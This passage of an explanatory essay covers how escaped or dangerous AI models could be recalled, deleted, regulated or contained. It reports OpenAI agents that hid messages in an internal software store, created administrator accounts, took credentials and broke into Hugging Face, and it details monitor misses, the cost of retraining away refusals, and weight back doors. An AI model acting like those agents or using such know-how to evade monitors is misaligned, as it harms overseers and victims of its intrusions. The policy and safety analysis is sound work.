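If a recall removed 99 per cent of a model's 100,000 copies, 1,000 would be left. The owner of any one of them could copy it again, and sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. If the number of copies then doubled every month, there would be 100,000 again in less than seven months.

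Getting rid of every copy is far harder than getting rid of 99 per cent of them. If each of the 100,000 copies independently has a chance *q* of surviving, the chance that none survives is (1 − *q*)^100,000. For that chance to be even 50 per cent, *q* has to be about 0.0000069, so the recall would need a 99.9993 per cent chance of removing each copy.

People who want to do harm are also more likely to keep their copies. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 original downloaders want to do harm. If the recall removes the model from 99 per cent of the harmless group but only 10 per cent of the dangerous one, 999 harmless people and 90 dangerous people still have it. The recall would have eliminated 98.9 per cent of all copies, even though 90 per cent of the dangerous people had kept theirs.

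A recall works much better against a defect that hurts the model's own users. If the model leaked its users' passwords, nearly everybody would want to delete it, just as CrowdStrike's customers wanted to remove the faulty file. Most of the harm from the remaining copies would fall on people who had ignored the warning. Recalls are worth preparing for, but they are weakest against the kind of model that worries people most.

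### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted a model, even one it never published. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. It is hard partly because ordinary training makes many copies. A developer trains a frontier model by running many instances of the weights on different chips, and regularly saves snapshots called checkpoints. A 90-day training run that saves one every hour produces 2,160 of them. To confirm that the model is gone, an inspector has to account for the later checkpoints as well as the final version, since many of them may be nearly as capable.

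Somebody could carry any of these terabyte-sized files out of the building. A tamper-proof log of every copy made of the weights would help, but Barnett points out that people may be able to extract them without using the logged system. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker reconstructs secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider, because the developer owns the hardware.

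Nuclear inspectors can detect when someone diverts uranium from a plant, because less uranium remains than the plant's records show. Copying a model's file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors can't detect a copy by checking what remains. A developer can destroy its disks in front of witnesses, but that doesn't prove that no other copies exist. Inspectors can't rely on finding a large building either, because a few chips are enough to run the model.

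Barnett asks whether one state could convince a rival that it had deleted a model, which is a demanding standard. A court dealing with a company might rely on sworn statements, audits and heavy penalties for lying. These measures would work reasonably well for businesses with a lot to lose, but they wouldn't work at all for people who deny having a copy.

If a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would at least monitor what that company runs on its chips and watch for attempts to send the weights out. He accepts that this may not be enough, because someone may have taken the weights before the monitoring began. If a developer has shared the weights with only a limited group, he thinks the authorities might still prevent further spread, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. He concludes that it would be far easier not to train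 such models at all.

His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports a halt to frontier AI development, but one can accept his account of deletion without sharing that goal. People who expect frontier models to remain only moderately dangerous have little reason to forbid training them, however hard they are to delete.

Deleting a model also becomes less useful as training an equivalent takes less computation. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that trend continued, a model that needs 10,000 GPUs to train today could be matched using a single GPU for the same amount of time after about 8.4 years at the slow rate, or about 2.2 years at the fast one. The estimates are too far apart to help much with planning, but at either rate even a perfect recall would only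 delay the return of a model with the same abilities.

### The EU's power to order a recall

The European Union can demand a recall by law. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation of the model has led to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, a condition the article does not attach to a recall.

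A provider that ignores such a request can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a small developer with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be three-quarters of a year's revenue. A foreign developer with no business or assets in Europe might refuse to pay.

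The Commission's AI Office may start what the Act calls a structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer in the worked case has already lost control of its 100,000 copies, so its most useful remaining commitment might be to hold back its next model.

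These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was talking mainly about closed models, which their providers can switch off to comply.

The Commission is not publicly known to have used the recall power by early December 2026. Its AI Office began with requests for information in late August, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. In some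 of the requests, the office asked how providers monitor the use of a model after they make it public. The developer of an open-weight model can monitor use of its own service but not of a copy on someone else's computer.

The legal meaning of recalling such a model is unclear. The Act defines recall for AI systems, in a passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, whereas Article 93 concerns models. Recalling a system that the provider has made available to deployers means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable its use. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy might fall outside the recall if the same definition applied to models. The developer might also comply by taking reasonable steps that left thousands of copies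 in use, since a measure only has to aim at these results to count as a recall.

Someone who alters a model can become a provider too, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally require the alteration to take more than a third of the computation used to train the original. People can remove a model's refusals with far less. The Commission therefore usually can't address a request under Article 93 to the person who makes an open-weight model more dangerous, although criminal law may still apply.

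The Act is stricter about what happens before release. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, whether or not they publish the weights.

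According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the law's main architects, complained that the Act doesn't apply to research and testing. Regnier disagreed, saying it can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The members also regretted that the EU had dropped plans to make AI providers liable for damage. Liability might do more than the recall power to discourage a reckless release, because a developer would have to consider the possible cost before publishing.

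### What California has required

California nearly enacted a law with an explicit shutdown duty. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of it.

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and stopping every copy and modified version "controlled by a developer". Supporters of open-weight models had complained that an earlier draft seemed to make developers responsible for switching off copies anywhere in the world. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, changed the wording to make clear that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. In the worked case, the developer could have met this duty by turning off its own servers, even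 if all 100,000 downloaded copies kept running.

Another part of SB 1047, which might have made more difference, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

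A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or unauthorised changes. The law counts giving other people a model to copy or modify as deployment, so a developer that publishes the weights of a new frontier model must publish a transparency report about it before or at the same time. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require anyone to recall a model or shut down released copies, and it does not allow the state to forbid a release. It therefore helps people learn what a developer knew, but adds nothing to the recall measures in the worked case.

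### Security, staged access and testing

Because recalls work so badly, most useful measures have to come before release. Barnett and colleagues considered six ways to limit the spread of dangerous models and know-how. They found no technological hurdles to restricting open releases or giving only selected users access to a model. They judged that securing model weights and secret training methods needs significant further work. They gave their lowest grade to models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

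The two measures with the lowest grade would let a developer publish a model and still limit what people do with it. The measures that are ready restrict access, so governments and companies have to decide whether they are worth the loss of openness. The grades are preliminary judgements by three people at one institute, though later experiments on retraining partly support the low grade.

How much security a model needs depends on who might steal its weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI companies should protect their models against terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but shouldn't try to keep out the most capable states. Keeping those states out could take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also argue that publicly releasing a model that can help with weapons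 of mass destruction could be much worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a public release would make it available to terrorists too. That comparison is persuasive only as long as the state keeps the stolen weights secure.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that developers could plant back doors in their weights, or merely claim to have done so, to deter thieves from using them. A similar back door might let a secret phrase switch off every copy of an open-weight model, but all the copies would then share a flaw. Anyone who learned the phrase could disable the copies hospitals use as well as those criminals use. Criminals could also try to remove the back door by retraining the model.

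Staged access lets a developer reconsider before publishing a model's weights. The developer might first offer the model only through its own servers, then give the weights to a few laboratories, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. It can withdraw the model completely during the first stage, and during the second it at least knows which laboratories to ask to delete their copies. But weights shared with a few laboratories can quickly become public through a leak, as LLaMA's did.

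Tests before release need to cover what other people could turn the model into. When OpenAI prepared to publish its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers first retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company hadn't rated as highly dangerous in either area. In biology, it was slightly better than existing open-weight models. Retraining a model this way is a much better test than checking whether the original version refuses dangerous requests. But the result depends on the retraining methods available at the time, and people can keep improving a published model for years.

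### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Since anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented a training method that was supposed to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested this defence and another, and found that small changes to the attack broke both. They warned that such defences are very hard to evaluate, because a safeguard may survive the attacks its inventors tried but fail against others.

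People can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They used a list of keywords to find documents that might bear on biological threats, then used a small AI model to decide which to remove from the training text. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and compared how well they answered questions relevant to biological weapons.

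The filtered models knew much less about these topics and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training had withstood.

Retraining on this scale is still cheap. It takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every token. One A100 chip working at 40 per cent of its rated speed could do that in about 28 hours, which would cost $28 to $56 at the rental prices Air and colleagues give. For a model a hundred times larger, it would cost about $2,800 to $5,600. The attacker also has to collect suitable text, which may be harder than paying for the chips. The experiment therefore shows that filtering makes an attack much more expensive than earlier safeguards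 did, but not how much a determined group would need to spend to undo the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves found another weakness, which was that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Someone could therefore recover some of what the filter had removed by connecting such a model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers. The person would first have to find the right papers, which was the difficulty Götting described for people without AI.

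Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Developers can remove specialised papers on viruses without making a model much worse at office work. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably ruin the model's ability to program. It is even less clear which documents developers would remove to stop a model from deceiving people. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* measured knowledge, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that a person needs more than that.

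In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported that removing individual words and word pieces from training data did less damage to useful abilities than removing whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation by a factor of about 7,000. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use. But even their largest models were far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has publicly shown that a filtered frontier model would still lack the removed knowledge after a well-funded attempt to retrain it.

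In the worked case, filtering might have prevented the problem, but it can't be added to the 100,000 copies afterwards. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed something, it has to pay for a new training run.

### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open-weight models argue that closed ones make everybody depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Events in 2026 illustrated this dependence. Boursorama reports that the US government heavily restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test the model. A European official expected this to happen again. Cornelißen cites the American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to show how quickly a model can become unavailable, and advises companies to try out a second supplier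 or a model they host themselves. A company that already has an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides, which protects the company but also makes a recall fail.

Supporters also value open weights because independent researchers can look inside a model, retrain it and publish what they find without asking the developer. Much of the evidence about the dangers of open weights comes from such work, including Palisade's experiments on self-replication. Developers of closed models could give outside researchers similar access, but they would choose the researchers and could withdraw the access.

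Open-weight models can also increase competition. If several companies can run the same model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it, and a small business can adapt it without negotiating with a large AI company. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which signed the July letter against a ban, have commercial reasons to want cheap models everywhere, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the opposite.

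Critics such as Barnett consider it decisive that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it later. This favours waiting when the possible harm is extreme and more testing would reveal something. It is a poor reason to hold back every model, because waiting also has drawbacks. Hugging Face, for example, would have been worse off in July without an open-weight model to analyse the attack.

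The two sides in the argument over a ban disagree less than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist, which would not affect most open-weight models. Someone who cares about competition among coding assistants could accept that limit, especially if developers could filter out the virology and still publish the model.

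Schneier's view that controlling access is futile raises a harder problem for the critics. A limit that only American and European developers observed would do little if a Chinese company published an equally capable model a few months later. Barnett proposes international verification, which would require the United States and China to cooperate far more closely than they do now. Hendrycks and colleagues expect less from limits on access, which they regard as a way to gain time for other preparations, such as protecting infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment.

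Whether a few months' delay justifies the restrictions depends on the danger. For a model that finds flaws in software, the delay helps only if people install the patches. For one that could help a novice make a pandemic virus, even a short delay could be valuable, but only if somebody uses it to prepare.

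## Emergency response to copies that are already spreading

Developers can't recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it, but responders can still try to stop the copies that are breaking into other people's machines. Suppose a security company finds an AI model on a hijacked server, installing itself on one new machine after another. The response has six steps, which overlap in practice:

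| Step | Who can act? | How fast? | What fails if the copies need no central service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the copies | Developers, security companies, machine owners | Minutes to months | No single log covers every copy |
| Attribute the attack | The same people, plus intelligence agencies | Days to months | There may be no account that leads to a person |
| Cut off computing power and credentials | Developers, cloud and internet providers | Minutes on their own servers, weeks in people's homes | No company can stop all the copies |
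| Patch vulnerable machines | Software makers and owners | Days to never | Very little |
| Remove the copies | Owners, or police with a court's permission | Days to months | Police can't send one command to every copy |
| Check for survivors | All of the above | Weeks, with no definite end | Nobody has a list of copies to check |

### How OpenAI's response went

OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of its response to the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so responding was much easier than it would be for anyone chasing escaped copies.

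On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking the hacking test, and saw that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The responders misjudged how serious the problem was, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

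OpenAI's monitors can't detect a copy that runs on somebody else's server. The server's owner or a security company would probably have to notice it. That takes a median of 10 days, long enough for copies that double every three days to multiply tenfold.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and it took four days to connect it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If a model runs on hijacked machines, there may be no second company with matching records. Responders who recover its weights could identify the model by comparing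 them with public ones, but the comparison wouldn't show who launched it.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used to exchange messages. By 23 July the staff had reported shutting down everything that ran the research model or its close relatives, and had locked down the weights. A cloud provider could do much the same on its own servers. Nobody has that much control over a hijacked television box in someone's home, though an internet provider can isolate the household's connection.

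Cutting off only some of the copies can backfire. When OpenAI rebuilt its system in early July, it took away the agents' shared credential and blocked the known weaknesses, but the agents soon found another route to the internet. An escaped model might also move elsewhere once it noticed responders closing in. Responders can prevent this by cutting off every copy at once, but organising that takes time, and the copies keep multiplying meanwhile.

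Responders also need to patch a machine before they put it back online. Restarting a device removed Mirai, the 2016 botnet, because the program existed only in the device's memory. But unpatched devices often caught it again within minutes.

Responders who remove the copies may still miss stored data that helps later ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found one more version of the research model still running. If a company can miss a running model on its own computers, responders are unlikely to find every copy on the internet.

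Responders could at least check a sample. If they examined 3,000 machines chosen at random from two million and found no copies, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one machine in 1,000 was infected. Almost 2,000 machines could still be infected.

### What police did to Emotet

Police have shut down large networks of hijacked computers before, including one built with Emotet, a program that spread mainly through email attachments. Its operators sold other criminals access to the infected machines. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

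In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over several hundred servers that controlled computers infected with the Emotet malware. The infected computers then began to contact police servers, and German investigators used this connection to send an update that made Emotet delete itself on 25 April. This cleaned up a huge network without investigators having to visit the machines or ask each owner to act.

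Emotet came back that November, when another criminal network, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it already controlled. By March 2022 the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected devices, less than a tenth of the earlier number. The takedown had interrupted Emotet for nearly ten months and left a smaller problem, but it hadn't stopped people who still had the code from starting again.

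A model that runs on each infected machine doesn't need instructions from a server, so police may have no server to seize. This makes a takedown harder, though the Gameover Zeus botnet suggests it may still be possible. Its infected machines passed instructions to one another, but in 2014 investigators exploited a weakness in how the machines shared addresses and redirected them to servers the authorities controlled.

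That worked because every machine ran the same program with the same weakness. Copies of a model share their flaws too. Responders who captured one copy could test it offline for an input that makes it stop, then try that input on the others. This is speculative, and whoever launched the model could retrain it to ignore the input, so this method might work only once.

### Why attribution matters

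The police who dealt with Emotet knew that criminals were behind it. A government might face a much larger attack without knowing whether the culprit was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND designed to explore this situation.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

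In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown. The participants had to recommend new actions.

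Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflict, because a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

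Waiting for certainty isn't a good option either, because copies that double every three days increase fivefold in a week. Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Even for these measures, participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down particular ones without shutting down everything. They also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

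The exercise supports the concern that a wrong guess about the culprit could turn an AI incident into a war. It is not evidence that such an attack is likely, because RAND chose the culprit in advance.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China to be in place before a crisis began. The two governments had tried to set one up before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Both sides became more interested after Anthropic unveiled Mythos in spring 2026.

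In late September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't give a start date for the channel or define an incident. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the countries were setting up the channel so they could promptly warn each other. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

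How the US and China define an AI incident will affect how early one warns the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's narrower definition, a government might say nothing about an agent that had broken into a server until it had done real damage. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

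A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame it on an escaped model. A government giving an honest warning might have to share logs or other technical evidence to be believed, which could reveal secrets about its most advanced systems. But even a warning the other side doubts might lead it to check before it retaliates.

### What a kill switch can stop

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems have no single plug to pull, because they run across many computers. Public discussion nonetheless often assumes that somebody could stop a rogue AI with a kill switch.

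OpenAI has said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but the system it described in August 2026 still depended on people. AI monitors review the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

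Responding within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in at Hugging Face. An hour would be too slow if an agent could send its weights out in minutes, but a limit on outgoing traffic can make the transfer take days.

A shutdown system also depends on the monitor that triggers it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so they may not be typical, but a model trying to avoid detection might choose similar methods.

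Even a perfect monitor and shutdown switch would work only on servers whose operators had installed them. If 90 per cent of the copies ran on such servers, the switch would stop those within minutes, but the other 10 per cent could keep multiplying.

But the switch removes a larger share of the model's computing power than of its copies. Suppose the model controls 400 H100 chips in data centres and two million television boxes, and the boxes together have only as much computing power as 40 H100s. Switching off the data-centre chips would remove 91 per cent of the model's computing power, even if most of the copies were on the boxes. The remaining copies could still spread, but they would be far too slow for a large hacking campaign.

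A switch built into the chips themselves could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. A stolen chip would stop working once its licence expired, wherever it was. However, all the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use the design, and it wouldn't affect older chips or television boxes. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade for technical readiness to controls at data centres, including kill switches for chips, and their lowest to controls built into the hardware.

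### Three last resorts

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, participants discussed options ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines the extreme end of this range. He asks what the United States could do quickly, alone and on a global scale if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he considers better whenever responders can identify specific targets.

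His first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space sends out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. But the pulse is that strong only over a small area, and buildings weaken it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold.

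Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody can know how much equipment this would destroy without trying it. Large data centres might survive better than ordinary homes, and people or robots could restore the model from backups afterwards. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people need to fight back. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, but his reasons support rejecting it more firmly.

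The second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The US government could try to make the main network operators stop directing traffic, but many are outside the United States. It could also try to disable the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run most of the system's top-level servers, but saved records would keep many connections working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links.

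Vermeer thinks the first two methods might work for a while, but that complete physical disconnection could not be done quickly enough to help. All three would disrupt banks, emergency services and power systems, and would leave existing copies in place. Responders would have to remove those copies without the internet, which is how most machines receive patches and how the police distributed their update against Emotet.

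Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need to break into machines and adapt at least as well as their target, so the responders might lose control of them too. Restrictions meant to keep a hunter under control could make it too weak to win, although having whole data centres available would give it an advantage.

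In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that hunted another worm called Blaster. It broke into Windows machines, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one that the US Navy and Marine Corps used. It could only follow fixed instructions, so its designer could predict its behavior far better than anyone could predict the behavior of an adaptable AI sent to hunt escaped copies.

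Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis so that local responses can be faster and less destructive. He also concludes that prevention is essential because there are no good last resorts. The rogue AI he describes is much more capable than any model known in 2026. All three options would be far out of proportion against something like the television-box botnet.

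### How much evidence to wait for

Responders can act early, when the evidence is weak but the measures are cheap, or wait until they are sure and may have only destructive measures left. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *e* the fraction of the damage that an action would prevent, *L* the damage without it, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

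Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 agents a day, and its monitor raises a false alarm for one in a thousand of them. Suppose also that a real breakout begins once every 1,000 days, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of breakouts. The monitor will raise about ten false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 11,000 will be real. If a breakout causes $100 million of damage and pausing the agent prevents all of it, each pause prevents $9,000 of damage on average. It is therefore clearly worth spending $500 to pause one agent for an hour, even though the alarm is almost certainly false, but not $1 million to pause all of the company's research for an hour.

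The calculation is very different for an internet shutdown. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so if a week without the internet cut that week's output by a fifth, it would cost about $400 billion. If the shutdown prevented half the damage, the AI would have to threaten more than $800 billion in damage to justify it, even if the threat were certain. Amodei's botnet, with possible losses in the hundreds of billions, would probably not justify a shutdown. A threat to most of humanity would, but only if the shutdown had a real chance of stopping it, and Vermeer gives good reasons to doubt that.

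Early action has drawbacks that the simple calculation leaves out. People who deal with ten false alarms a day may stop taking alarms seriously and miss a real one. A cloud provider that cuts off a suspicious customer might be cutting off a hospital. These are good reasons to start with small, reversible measures, such as pausing one agent or blocking its outgoing traffic, and to go further only if the evidence gets stronger.

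People also need permission to act before they are sure. If an engineer has to justify every pause to a manager who wants results, the engineer will probably wait for better evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when staff can't rule out a real problem. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were scanning the network and exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. Under the new rule, they would probably have had to stop the test.
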